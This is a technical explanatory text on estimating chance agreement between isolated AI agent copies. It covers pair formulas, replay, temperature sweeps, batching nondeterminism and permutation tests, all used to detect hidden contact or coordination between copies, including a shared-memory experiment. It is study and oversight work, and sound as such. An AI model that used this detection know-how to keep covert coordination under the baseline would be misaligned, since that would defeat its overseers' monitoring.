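Suppose that 50 isolated runs on the three-answer question give A 35 times, B 10 times and C 5 times. Squaring the observed shares gives 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. This is slightly too high as an estimate, because it allows a run to be paired with itself, and a run always matches itself. The remedy is to draw the two runs of a pair without replacement:

estimated agreement = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1) + c(c − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

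where a, b and c are the counts of the three answers and n is the number of runs. Here that is (35 × 34 + 10 × 9 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49) = 1,300 / 2,450 = 0.531. Equivalently, 650 of the 1,225 distinct pairs match. Ballestero and colleagues use this formula for self-agreement. Biologists know one minus the same quantity as Simpson's index of diversity, which *Software for selecting the most informative sets of genomic loci* applies to types of microbe.

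If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true agreement rate is 0.54. Squaring is closer to this than the pair formula in this example only because the counts match the true probabilities exactly, which rarely happens. In most samples the counts are off by a few runs, and on average these errors raise the sum of squares. Over many samples of 50 runs, squaring averages 0.549 and the pair formula averages 0.54. With only five runs, squaring would average 0.632, and a baseline that is 9 points too high could hide a real excess.

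When the two original agents had different contexts, the investigator needs a separate set of reruns for each context. The investigator can then multiply the answer shares from the two sets without a correction, because no run can be paired with itself.

The estimate is less precise than it would be with 1,225 independent pairs, because each run belongs to 49 pairs. The binomial formula, which assumes independence, would give a standard error of √(0.531 × 0.469 / 1,225) = 0.014. But if a single run had answered C instead of A, the estimate would have dropped from 0.531 to 0.507, more than 1.5 times that standard error.

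The correct formula adds a term for pairs that share a run. Take three runs from a model with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Run 1 matches both run 2 and run 3 only if all three agree, which has probability 0.7³ + 0.2³ + 0.1³ = 0.352. If the two matches were independent, the probability would be 0.54² = 0.2916. The difference, 0.0604, is the covariance between two pairs that share a run. Each pair shares a run with 96 others, so

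variance = (0.54 × 0.46 + 96 × 0.0604) / 1,225 = 0.0049

and the standard error is about 0.07, five times the binomial figure. A rough 95% interval for the baseline runs from 0.39 to 0.67. The simpler formula for large samples in *Software for selecting the most informative sets of genomic loci*,

variance = (4/n) × [sum of p³ − (sum of p²)²]

also gives a standard error of 0.07. The covariance disappears only when all the answers that a model gives are equally likely, and in that case the binomial formula is right.

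With many questions, the investigator averages the estimates across them. Li and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole questions, which keeps all the pairs from one question together. They note that these intervals do not account for the variation that new random seeds would introduce.

### Groups of more than two

For larger groups, the investigator can assemble synthetic groups from the isolated runs by drawing, say, five of the 50 at random and recording a statistic such as whether all five agree or how many different answers they give. Repeating the draw thousands of times shows how the statistic varies among groups that had no contact.

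In the three-answer example, five isolated copies all give the same answer 16.8% of the time, so an operator whose five agents agreed unanimously on one such task in six would have no reason to suspect contact. The sample of 50 runs gives a slightly lower estimate of 15.3%, because 324,885 of the 2,118,760 possible groups of five are unanimous. The standard error of this estimate is about 8 percentage points, even with so many groups, because the groups all reuse the same 50 runs.

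Each synthetic group should have the same structure as the real group. If the real group had a planner, a programmer and a reviewer with different instructions, each synthetic group needs one run from each role. If all the members received the same hint, every run in a synthetic group must have that hint in its context, or the baseline will be too low.

The same method can test whether communication improves a group's performance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analysed results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Five agents answered each question alone and then debated it. Accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run, 71.5% after debate, and 74.7% for a majority vote over the five answers given before the debate. Accuracy was therefore higher after debate than for a single run, but about 3 points lower than for the vote, which represents a group with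 no contact.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent may work through dozens of steps, choosing an action and reading the result at each one. There are two ways to rerun it. A full rerun repeats the whole episode from the original task, without contact with other copies. A context replay restores the recorded history up to a chosen step and lets the model continue from there.

| | Full rerun | Context replay from step t |
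|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Model, settings, task, starting files | The same, plus every recorded action and result before step t |
| Drawn afresh | Every action | The action at step t and, if the run continues, all later ones |
| Agreement that the baseline absorbs | Whatever the copies shared at the start | Also whatever the recorded histories brought about |

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses context replay to find which step caused an agent to fail. The method restores the exact state before a step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. It then has the same model choose again and continue to the end of the run, and repeats this many times. Redrawing one step also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the decisive step comes after it. An investigator interested in one decision should therefore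 stop each replay once the model has made that decision. Continuing to the end measures agreement on the final outcome, which also depends on the later draws.

A replay is useful only if the restored state matches the original. Hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, so Shah reports how often the replayed model repeats the recorded action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office of an online shop. Before continuing from a chosen step, its program repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. This is harder outside a simulation, where repeating an action such as a refund has real consequences. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools for this reason.

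Canale and Soulis tested whether changing one action could rescue a failed run. They compared continuations from the changed action with continuations from the agent's original action, restored in the same way. The second set, which they call a placebo, controls for the effect of restarting and for the agent's chance of recovering by itself. Restarting from the original action often changed the outcome. Of 65 runs that had originally succeeded, only 41 succeeded again in at least four of five continuations. A recorded run is only one sample of the agent's possible behavior, so a baseline for agreement also needs several continuations from each restored state.

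*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) prefers replay to full reruns because full reruns cost more and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. That is a good argument for using replay to isolate the effect of one change, but replay would suppress divergence that an investigator needs to measure to find how often isolated copies end up with the same plan.

Replay can also hide the effect of contact between copies if the restored context includes a message from one to the other. Suppose copy 1 answers the three-answer question and sends its answer to copy 2, which repeats it 60% of the time and otherwise answers independently. The two agree in 60% + 40% × 54% = 81.6% of cases. If the investigator restores copy 2's context from after the message arrived, the replayed copy also agrees with copy 1 in 81.6% of cases. The measured excess over the baseline is then zero, although the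 message raised agreement by 27.6 percentage points. Restoring the context from before the message gives the correct baseline of 54%.

Deleting the message from the recorded history may not be enough. Copy 2 may already have written "use A, as suggested" in its notes, or opened only the files that A requires, and the replayed model will read those traces too. A baseline meant to measure the total effect of contact must therefore start before the first contact. If the agents exchanged messages from the beginning, the whole run must be repeated.

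Replaying from a later step tests only whether anything linked the copies after that step. To measure the effect of a single message, the investigator can restore the context just before the message and compare continuations with and without it. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a related method for teams of agents that fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent, and follows what happens next.

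### How far equivalent set-ups differ

Two sets of runs will give somewhat different results even when no agent receives anything from another. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured this difference in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, which set out to test two ways for agents to share information about failed attempts. The first, called pull, put a summary of earlier failures at the start of the agent's instructions. The second, called intercept, added a warning whenever an agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. A third set-up had no sharing. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the customer-service agent and the customer on 100 retail tasks, at temperature zero.

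Each set-up attempted every task twice. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to share, so all three set-ups should have behaved alike. In a separate check on ten tasks, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy confirmed that the first requests to the model were byte-for-byte identical. After that, the simulated customer's wording could differ from run to run, and the conversations could diverge.

The cleanest comparison is between intercept and no sharing, because pull still ran some extra code when it had nothing to add. On the first attempts, no sharing succeeded on 10 percentage points more tasks than intercept. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment, the gap was zero. The combined gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. The largest gap, 18 points between pull and intercept, was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, but it reversed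 to −3 points in the repeat. The combined gap for that pair is 7.5 points, with an upper bound of about 15.

These figures are gaps in success rates. A small gap can hide a lot of disagreement, because tasks that only one set-up solved cancel out tasks that only the other solved. Across both experiments, the intercept and no-sharing set-ups either both succeeded or both failed on 142 of 200 paired attempts, or 71%. They disagreed on the other 29%, even though the runs were equivalent and at temperature zero.

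The same 29% explains much of the gap in success rates. If two set-ups are equally good and each task has a 29% chance of ending differently, the gap over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points in either direction. Most of the 15-point bound therefore comes from the limited number of tasks. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reran each set-up against itself on 30 tasks, the gaps were at most about 3 points, but a sample that small could easily miss a larger difference.

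The bound applies to one model and one kind of task. On 30 airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no gap between set-ups, while on 30 retail tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed gaps of 3 to 20 points. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list ten published gains from coordination, seven of which are below 12 points, but they warn that those studies used other models, tasks and measures. Their own 18-point gap is the more useful warning, because it would have looked like a real difference with one set of reruns, and only the second set showed that it wasn't.

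### When removing contact removes the behaviour

Isolation can make the behaviour under study impossible, and then the reruns cannot show how often it happens by chance. In the shared-memory experiment, for example, two of the four copies in each group held halves of one calculation. One might know a number whose digits add up to 34 and the other a number whose digits add up to 39, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. The other two copies had separate problems they could solve alone. The prompt described the store as a place for the agent's own intermediate results and never mentioned other agents.

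Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a group as coordinating if any copy read a value that another copy had written. They also counted joint successes, in which both halves of the pair submitted the right answer. As a control, they removed the store, the paragraph that described it, and the commands for using it. Coordination fell to zero, but they note that this result holds by construction, since there was nothing left to read. It therefore gives no estimate of how often copies with a store would read one another's values by accident.

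The control is more informative about joint success, because a copy without a store can still guess. GPT-5-nano achieved joint success in 15 of 49 groups with the store and in none of 49 without it, which puts the rate of joint success by chance below about 7%. But joint success is stricter than agreement, since two copies could submit the same wrong answer. Counting how often the two members of a pair gave the same answer without a store, right or wrong, could provide a baseline for agreement.

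A later experiment made the store private, so that each copy saw only its own notes, and left the prompts and commands unchanged. Joint success for GPT-6 Astra fell from 49 of 50 groups to none, and from 47 of 50 to none in the second researcher's version. The copies holding the two halves still wrote notes in all 50 groups, as they had with the shared store, so the notes were not evidence of an attempt to communicate. The private store therefore provides a real baseline for writing notes, though not for reading another copy's notes, which was still impossible.

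Copies sometimes read each other's results by accident. In one group, the two copies had separate problems, but each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their result as "eighth_term". The second result replaced the first, so the copy that had written 52 read back 77, ignored it and correctly submitted 52. This counted as a read across agents. In the second researcher's version with reworded prompts, copies of GPT-5-nano coordinated by this measure in 17 of 50 groups, although none of them had listed the store's contents. In 61 of the 76 reads, the copy was returning to a name it had used itself, often "calc" or "temp". Excluding reads of names the reader had already written to reduced the count from 17 groups to 2.

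These collisions are also chance agreement, since copies of one model tend to pick the same names. An investigator could use private-store runs to estimate how often they occur. Merging the logs of four isolated copies in time order, as if they had shared one store, would create a synthetic group, and the investigator could then count the reads that would have returned another copy's value. Only the first such read in each group would be reliable, because a copy that found an unexpected value might have acted differently from then on.

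## How does temperature change the baseline, and what can a temperature sweep show?

Temperature changes the answer probabilities and therefore the agreement expected by chance, so isolated reruns have to use the original temperature. In a temperature sweep, an investigator measures agreement at several temperatures, both among isolated copies and among the copies under suspicion, and compares the two curves.

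### When the answer is a single draw

If the whole answer is one token, a formula gives the baseline at every temperature. The sampler in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p(a) is the probability of answer a at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

p(a)^(1/T) / [p(a)^(1/T) + p(b)^(1/T) + p(c)^(1/T) + …]

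Squaring these probabilities and adding them up gives

self-agreement at T = [sum of p^(2/T)] / [sum of p^(1/T)]²

At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2. For the model that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the numerator is 0.7⁴ + 0.2⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.2418 and the denominator is (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²)² = 0.2916, so self-agreement is 0.2418 / 0.2916 ≈ 0.83.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Self-agreement |
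|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | 0.39 |
| Very high | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.33 |

As temperature falls towards zero, self-agreement approaches 1, unless several answers tie as the most probable. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) restates a 1965 theorem which implies that self-agreement never rises with temperature. Lowering the temperature never decreases the sum of a convex function of the probabilities, and self-agreement is such a sum because it adds up their squares.

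How fast the curve falls depends on how strongly the model prefers one answer. If the three probabilities were 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005, isolated copies would still agree 92% of the time at T = 2. Agreement that persists at a high temperature is therefore not evidence of contact.

The pooled baseline, which uses answer frequencies over all questions together, can rise with temperature even as self-agreement falls. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the theorem does not hold after averaging over inputs. Suppose that at T = 1 a model chooses A with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.45 on another, and otherwise chooses B. Near T = 0 it always answers A to the first and B to the second, so self-agreement is 100% and the pooled baseline is 50%. Raising the temperature to T = 1 lowers mean self-agreement to 66% but raises the pooled baseline to 56%. An investigator who used the pooled baseline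 would conclude that chance agreement had gone up.

### When the answer has several tokens

Most answers are longer than one token, and the sampler applies temperature to each token separately, because applying it to whole answers would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. The single-draw formula can therefore be badly wrong for a whole answer.

Suppose a model has to name a city. At T = 1, its first token is "San" with probability 0.6 and "Paris" with probability 0.4. "Paris" completes the answer, while "San" leads to ten equally likely cities. Each of those ten has probability 0.06, so self-agreement is 0.4² + 10 × 0.06² = 0.196.

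At a low temperature, the sampler almost always starts with "San", because that is the likelier first token, even though Paris is the likeliest answer. The ten cities stay equally likely at any temperature, so agreement approaches 1/10. If q is the probability of "San" at temperature T, then

self-agreement = q²/10 + (1 − q)²

| Temperature | Formula applied to whole answers | Actual self-agreement |
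|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Very high | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Over most of the range, raising the temperature makes these copies agree more. Exact ties like the one among the ten cities are rare in real models, but the effect does not require them. If one city had an 11% chance after "San" and the other nine had 9.9% each, self-agreement would still fall below 10% as the temperature dropped. It would return to 20% only at about T = 0.06, then approach 100% as the temperature dropped further.

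*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the token-by-token method myopic. In its example, a model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and says something irrelevant the rest of the time. Lowering the temperature removes the irrelevant answers, but also "close door", because "tap" is twice as likely as "close" to be the first word. Isolated copies would then agree 50% of the time, compared with 33% if temperature acted on whole answers.

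Mattei and Loureiro use a similar counterexample to show that raising the temperature can make a model's output less varied, as measured by its entropy. The output is two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after a 0 it is nearly always 0. With their numbers, self-agreement rises from 34.7% at T = 0.1 to 36.6% at T = 0.5. They leave open how much this matters in real language models.

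A model that reasons before it answers may sample thousands of tokens, any of which can make its answer more or less predictable. The investigator therefore can't infer the baseline at T = 0.5 from reruns at T = 1, and has to measure it separately at each temperature.

### Comparing the two curves

If the suspected copies are not linked, they should agree as often as isolated copies do at every temperature, apart from sampling error. An excess that persists across temperatures suggests that something connects the runs, and is less likely than an excess at a single temperature to come from a lucky sample or a mismatched setting.

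The gap can change size even when the link between the copies does not. In the table below, isolated copies answer A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1. In the second row, software overwrites copy 2's answer with copy 1's in 20% of cases. In the third row, copy 2 reads copy 1's answer and then draws its own.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copies | 82.9% | 54.0% | 39.1% |
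| Software overwrites 20% of answers | 86.3% | 63.2% | 51.2% |
| Copy 2 reads copy 1's answer | 88.5% | 63.2% | 45.8% |

With the software, the excess over the baseline grows from 3.4 points to 12.2 as temperature rises, but only because a lower baseline leaves more room for agreement to increase. The chance-corrected score is 0.20 at every setting, so it is a better basis for comparing temperatures than the raw gap. Near T = 0, isolated copies of this model almost always agree, so even complete copying would barely raise the agreement rate.

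A message has a different effect because it changes the model's token probabilities, which temperature also changes. At T = 1, copy 2 answers A with probability 0.76 after reading "A", the same as if it repeated the message 20% of the time. At T = 2, that probability falls to 0.56 and the chance-corrected score drops to 0.11. At T = 0.5, the score is 0.32.

The shape of the curve does not show whether the link is a message. In the earlier example of a hint given to both copies, the score falls from 0.21 at T = 1 to 0.12 at T = 2, much like the score for a message. Copies with identical prompts would agree fully at any temperature if they shared a random seed or if software always copied the answer from one to the other.

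Temperature can also change whether copies make contact at all. Suppose an agent decides in a single draw whether to leave a note for others, with probability 0.3 of leaving one at T = 1. That probability would be 16% at T = 0.5 and 40% at T = 2. A higher temperature may also make the note harder to read or lead an agent to misspell its filename. If the gap closes at some temperature, the copies may have stopped exchanging anything useful, so the result does not show that the gap at other temperatures arose by chance.

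An experimenter can separate these effects by saving the messages that agents wrote at the original temperature and giving them to fresh copies at each setting. The messages then stay constant, and only the copies' responses to them vary. The isolated copies also need reruns at the same settings, so a sweep over five temperatures with 50 runs each takes 250 isolated runs for every question and context.

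### Measured effects of temperature

Ballestero and colleagues measured the isolated curve at each model's default temperature and at the lowest and highest temperatures it allowed. They repeated their naming experiment at the two extremes, with no reward, a reward for matching or a reward for differing, and compared the results with those at the default. The comparison covered ten of the original 16 models. Of the other six, the provider had withdrawn one, and the rest produced unintelligible output at an extreme setting or did not allow such settings.

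Average self-agreement was higher at the lowest temperature than at the default under all three sets of instructions, and the differences were statistically significant. It was lower at the highest temperature than at the default under all three, but none of those differences was significant. Both changes are in the direction the single-draw formula predicts, so reversals like the one in the city example were evidently too rare or too small to change the direction of the averages.

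The weak result at the highest temperature does not show that raising the temperature has little effect. Ten models are a small sample, and dropping those that became unintelligible probably removed some of the models that temperature affected most. The distance from the default temperature to the extremes also varied, because half of the original 16 models had a default of 1 and the other half 0.5.

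Temperature mattered less than the choice of model in at least one respect. Without incentives, self-agreement ranged from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Gemma3-27B, although both ran at a temperature of 0.5. At both temperature extremes, models matched one another more often than people did when rewarded for matching, and differed less often than people did when rewarded for differing.

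### Settings that limit a sweep

Many current models do not let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, and requests that specify it go through with the value ignored. A sweep would then show the same agreement at every setting, which the investigator might mistake for a robust result. OpenAI's interface returns an error instead. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the error message for a temperature of 0.2, according to which only the default of 1 is allowed.

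According to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on the forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". A sweep at that level would test the model without reasoning, so it would not give a baseline for agents that reasoned.

If the temperature is fixed, an investigator can vary the instructions instead. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time on average, compared with 27% when models were told only that they would earn a reward for differing. The investigator would have to give the new instructions to both the suspected copies and the isolated ones. Those instructions may change the behaviour under study more than a new temperature would.

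High temperatures can also produce many stray replies, because the model samples from its whole vocabulary rather than a short list of answers. Suppose that A, B and C together have probability 0.999 at T = 1, and that 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. The model then picks a stray token 0.1% of the time at T = 1, but 86% of the time at T = 2. Self-agreement at T = 2 is 39% if the investigator discards stray replies, and less than 1% if the investigator counts them as disagreements.

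*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes how sampling from this unreliable tail can degrade text even at T = 1, and how truncating the tail reduces the problem. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen threshold, and min-p drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's.

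Truncation changes the baseline too. With top-p set to 0.85 at T = 1, the three-answer model loses C, and self-agreement rises from 54% to 65%. What happens at other temperatures depends on the order of operations:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 83% | 54% | 39% |
| Temperature first, then top-p | 100% | 65% | 39% |
| Top-p first, then temperature | 86% | 65% | 55% |

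If the suspected agents ran with truncation and the reruns did not, the investigator could find 11 points of excess agreement at T = 1 between copies that had never been in contact. The reruns therefore have to use the same temperature and truncation settings, and software that applies them in the same order.

### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, isolated copies with the same context do not always agree, as Thinking Machines found with its Feynman prompt. They differ because rounding varies with the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites work that found such variation in final answers as well as wording.

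The problem may be worse for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter a model's responses. In reasoning models, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. A baseline of 100% at temperature zero would then be too high, and using it could hide real contact between copies.

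Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation caused by batching. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this variation from the randomness of sampling, which a seed does control. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the same small numerical differences can also change token probabilities, and so the sampled text, at temperatures above zero.

Rounding can also be a shared cause of agreement. Thinking Machines notes that most software for matrix multiplication gives a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. Two copies that send the same prompt at the same moment may end up in the same batch and get identical rounding, while reruns spread over a day run in batches of many different sizes. Suppose a near-tie comes out as A in large batches and as B in small ones, and the two sizes are equally common. Two copies in the same batch agree every time, but reruns at random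 moments agree only half the time. The 50-point excess would look like strong evidence of contact, although the copies never communicated.

An investigator can reduce this risk by launching the reruns in pairs, with the same timing as the original copies. Someone who controls the server can instead use batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a test by Thinking Machines, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, while the standard software took 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks, the programs that run models for many users, have begun to adopt this approach. But if the original agents ran on ordinary servers, batch-invariant reruns would lack variation that those agents had, and the baseline would again be too high.

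## How does a permutation test build a baseline from recorded data?

Isolated reruns require access to the model and to each copy's original context. An investigator who has only logs can instead use a permutation test, which compares the recorded data with rearranged versions of itself. Suppose many pairs of agents answered one question, and the two members of each pair often agreed. The investigator swaps partners between pairs in the data, and the agreement rates after swapping form the baseline. Swapping should make little difference to the agreement rate if nothing linked the members of each pair, but would usually lower it if they had exchanged messages.

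### Exchangeability and the p-value

The comparison is fair only if, under the null model, the rearranged data were as likely to occur as the recorded data, a property called exchangeability. Yuan and Shou (2025), in *Permute-match tests detect significant correlations between time series despite nonstationarity*, call a set of trials exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same joint probability. Exchangeable results need not be independent. For example, the first five cards from a shuffled deck are equally likely to come in any order, but they are not independent because the first card cannot appear again as the second.

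In the example, the second members of the pairs all ran the same model on the same question, so under the null model it doesn't matter which first member each was paired with. Yuan and Shou prove that only one side has to be exchangeable, so the first members could have had different instructions as long as the second members all had the same context.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the share of pairs that agree, and compute it for the recorded data.
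2. Rearrange the data at random in a way that the null model treats as equally likely.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. Count the rearrangements whose statistic is at least as extreme as the recorded one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number at least as extreme) / (1 + number of random rearrangements)

If 12 of 999 random rearrangements give at least as much agreement as the recorded pairs, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The average agreement over the rearrangements is the baseline for computing excess agreement.

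The formula adds one to both counts because the recorded arrangement is itself one of the possibilities. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that leaving this out produces too many false positives. With 20 rearrangements and a 5% threshold, the false-positive rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%, for a statistic without ties. The error matters more with many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 rearrangements each, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Someone who screens thousands of pairs of agents would have the same problem.

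The rearrangements should also form a group in the mathematical sense, as Hemerik and Goeman (2014) show in *Exact testing with random permutations*. The set must include leaving the data unchanged, each rearrangement must have one in the set that undoes it, and any two in a row must have the same effect as a single rearrangement in the set. Swaps that give every copy a new partner do not form a group, because two in a row can return some copies to their original partners. A test that uses only these swaps therefore loses its guarantee against false positives.

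### Swapping partners between groups

Suppose that four pairs answer the same prompt, and their answers are AA, BB, AA and BB. Agreement is perfect. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four second members to the four first members:

| Pairs that agree | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 |

Four of the 24 assignments give perfect agreement, because swapping the two second members who answered A changes nothing, and neither does swapping the two who answered B. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 1/6, which is weak evidence of a link even though every pair agreed. The formula gives the same figure, since 3 of the other 23 assignments also have perfect agreement and (1 + 3) / (1 + 23) = 1/6.

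The average agreement over all 24 assignments is 50%, which is the pooled baseline for this prompt. The test estimates the baseline from the suspected copies' own answers, without rerunning the model.

If the four pairs had answered AA, BB, CC and DD, only the original assignment would give perfect agreement, and p would be 1/24, or 0.042. With n pairs there are n! assignments, so no result can have a p-value below 1/n!. The floor is 1/6 for three pairs and 1/120 for five. Repeated answers raise it. If a pairs answer A, b pairs answer B and c pairs answer C, with perfect agreement throughout, then

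p = (a! × b! × c!) / n!

If nine of ten pairs answer AA and one answers BB, the permutation test gives p = 1/10. The test therefore has little power to detect agreement beyond chance when a model strongly favours one answer, even if every pair agrees.

If both members of every pair had the same context, the investigator can rearrange all eight answers in the first example instead of only the second members' answers. There are 105 ways to divide eight answers into four pairs, and 9 of them give perfect agreement, so p falls from 0.167 to 0.086. Rearranging all eight would not be valid if one member of each pair was a planner and the other a reviewer, because planners' answers are not interchangeable with reviewers'.

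A permutation test can combine data from several prompts by swapping partners only within each prompt. Suppose two pairs answer each of five prompts, one pair with AA and the other with BB. Each prompt allows two ways to assign partners, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combined assignments, and only the original has perfect agreement on every prompt. The p-value is therefore 1/32, or 0.031, even though no single prompt could give a value below 1/2. Prompts on which every copy gives the same answer do not change the p-value.

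An operator who suspects one pair can compare its first member with the second member of every pair. The p-value is the share of second members that match the first member at least as well as its actual partner does. As Yuan and Shou point out, the p-value can reach 0.05 only with at least 20 trials. With one-word answers, the shared answer must also be rare. If 3 of 20 second members gave it, including the partner, p is 0.15.

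Swapping detects only links between particular partners. In the three-answer example, if copy 2 repeats copy 1's answer in 20% of cases, real pairs agree 63.2% of the time and swapped pairs 54%, so the test would detect the link with enough pairs. But if messages led every pair to answer A, both figures would be 100% and p would be 1. Compared with a rerun baseline of 54%, the excess would be 46 points.

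### Why the prompts must match

Suppose four pairs of copies each receive a different question, and both members of every pair answer correctly, giving Paris, Rome, Tokyo and Cairo. Swapping partners across questions matches different answers, such as Paris with Tokyo, so only the original pairing out of 24 gives perfect agreement, and p = 1/24. But two copies that both know the capital of France will agree on it without any contact.

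Swapping answers across prompts tests a weaker null model that fixes only how often each answer occurs overall. It uses the pooled baseline, so a low p-value may reflect only the shared prompt.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that permuting all the data tests whether two variables are independent overall, while permuting only within groups that share the same value of a third variable tests whether they are independent given that variable. For copies of a model, the third variable is the prompt and anything else in the context that affects the answer.

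Logs from real use may contain many similar prompts but few identical ones. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) examines tests that shuffle data points with similar values of the third variable, which here is the prompt. It derives an upper limit on the power of any valid test when values rarely repeat. If nearly every prompt in a log is unique, the investigator therefore has to assume that some prompts are similar enough to treat alike.

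In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) analyze tests in which the investigator forms groups from the data, for example by putting a fixed number of similar cases in each. They bound the false-positive rate for any statistic, and show that in a linear model small groups of constant size can do as well as groups that grow with the data. For this purpose, however, prompts count as similar only if their answer probabilities are similar. Two multiple-choice questions with almost the same wording can have different answer probabilities if their options are in a different order.

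### Permute-match tests

With three pairs, the ordinary test cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Yuan and Shou developed permute-match tests for experiments with so few replicates. These tests need a measure of how similar any two copies' outputs are, such as the share of steps on which two agents took the same action. A perfect match occurs when every first member is strictly more similar to its own partner than to any other pair's second member. Under the null model, the probability of a perfect match with n pairs is at most 1/nⁿ, which is 1/27 for three pairs and 1/256 for four.

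The bound follows from a short argument. Hold the second members' outputs fixed, and let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the probabilities that a new first member would be most similar to output 1, output 2 and so on. These probabilities add up to at most 1. If the first members are independent of one another and of the second members, the probability that each is most similar to its own partner is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

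This product is largest when every factor equals 1/n, and it is then 1/nⁿ.

The test has two versions. In the simultaneous version, a perfect match on either side, first members or second members, gives p = 2/nⁿ, where n is the number of pairs. In the sequential version, the investigator picks one side in advance. A perfect match on that side gives p = 1/nⁿ, and a perfect match only on the other side gives p = 2/nⁿ. If there is no perfect match, both versions use the ordinary permutation p-value. With three pairs, 1/27 is 0.037 and 2/27 is 0.074, so only the sequential version can reach 0.05.

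Yuan and Shou applied the sequential version to three videos of zebrafish, each showing a different group of ten, to test whether the fish swam faster when they faced the same way. Speed and alignment from the same video were more strongly correlated than speed from one video and alignment from another. This perfect match gave p = 1/27, or 0.037.

The lower floor requires a stronger assumption. The ordinary test requires the trials on one side to be exchangeable, but permute-match tests require the trials on each side to be independent and identically distributed, because the argument above multiplies their probabilities. Pairs of agents would not meet this condition if they all read from one cache, or if some ran before a model update and others after it.

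Ties also rule out a perfect match. In the AA, BB, AA, BB example, the first member of pair 1 matches both its own partner and the second member of pair 3, so p remains 1/6. The answers AA, BB, CC and DD would give p = 1/256 in the sequential version, compared with 1/24 in the ordinary test. Permute-match tests are therefore most useful for long outputs, where exact ties are rare.

### Time trends and autocorrelation

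When agents act over many rounds, shuffling the rounds instead of the partners treats round 1 and round 20 as interchangeable, which they seldom are.

Suppose two agents with no contact both answer A in the first ten rounds and B in the last ten, because the task changes halfway through. They agree in every round. There are 184,756 ways to order one agent's ten As and ten Bs, and only one gives perfect agreement, so shuffling rounds gives a p-value of about 0.000005. Swapping whole runs between groups correctly gives a p-value of 1, because agents in other groups also answer A and then B, so agreement stays at 100% after every swap.

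The problem can arise without a trend if agents tend to repeat themselves, a case of autocorrelation (dependence between successive values in one series). Suppose each agent picks A or B with equal probability in round 1, keeps that answer for ten rounds, and then picks again for the last ten. Two isolated agents will have identical sequences with ten As and ten Bs one time in eight, and shuffling rounds will again give p = 0.000005. The p-value is this small because the test treats each agent's 20 answers as separate draws when the agent made only two.

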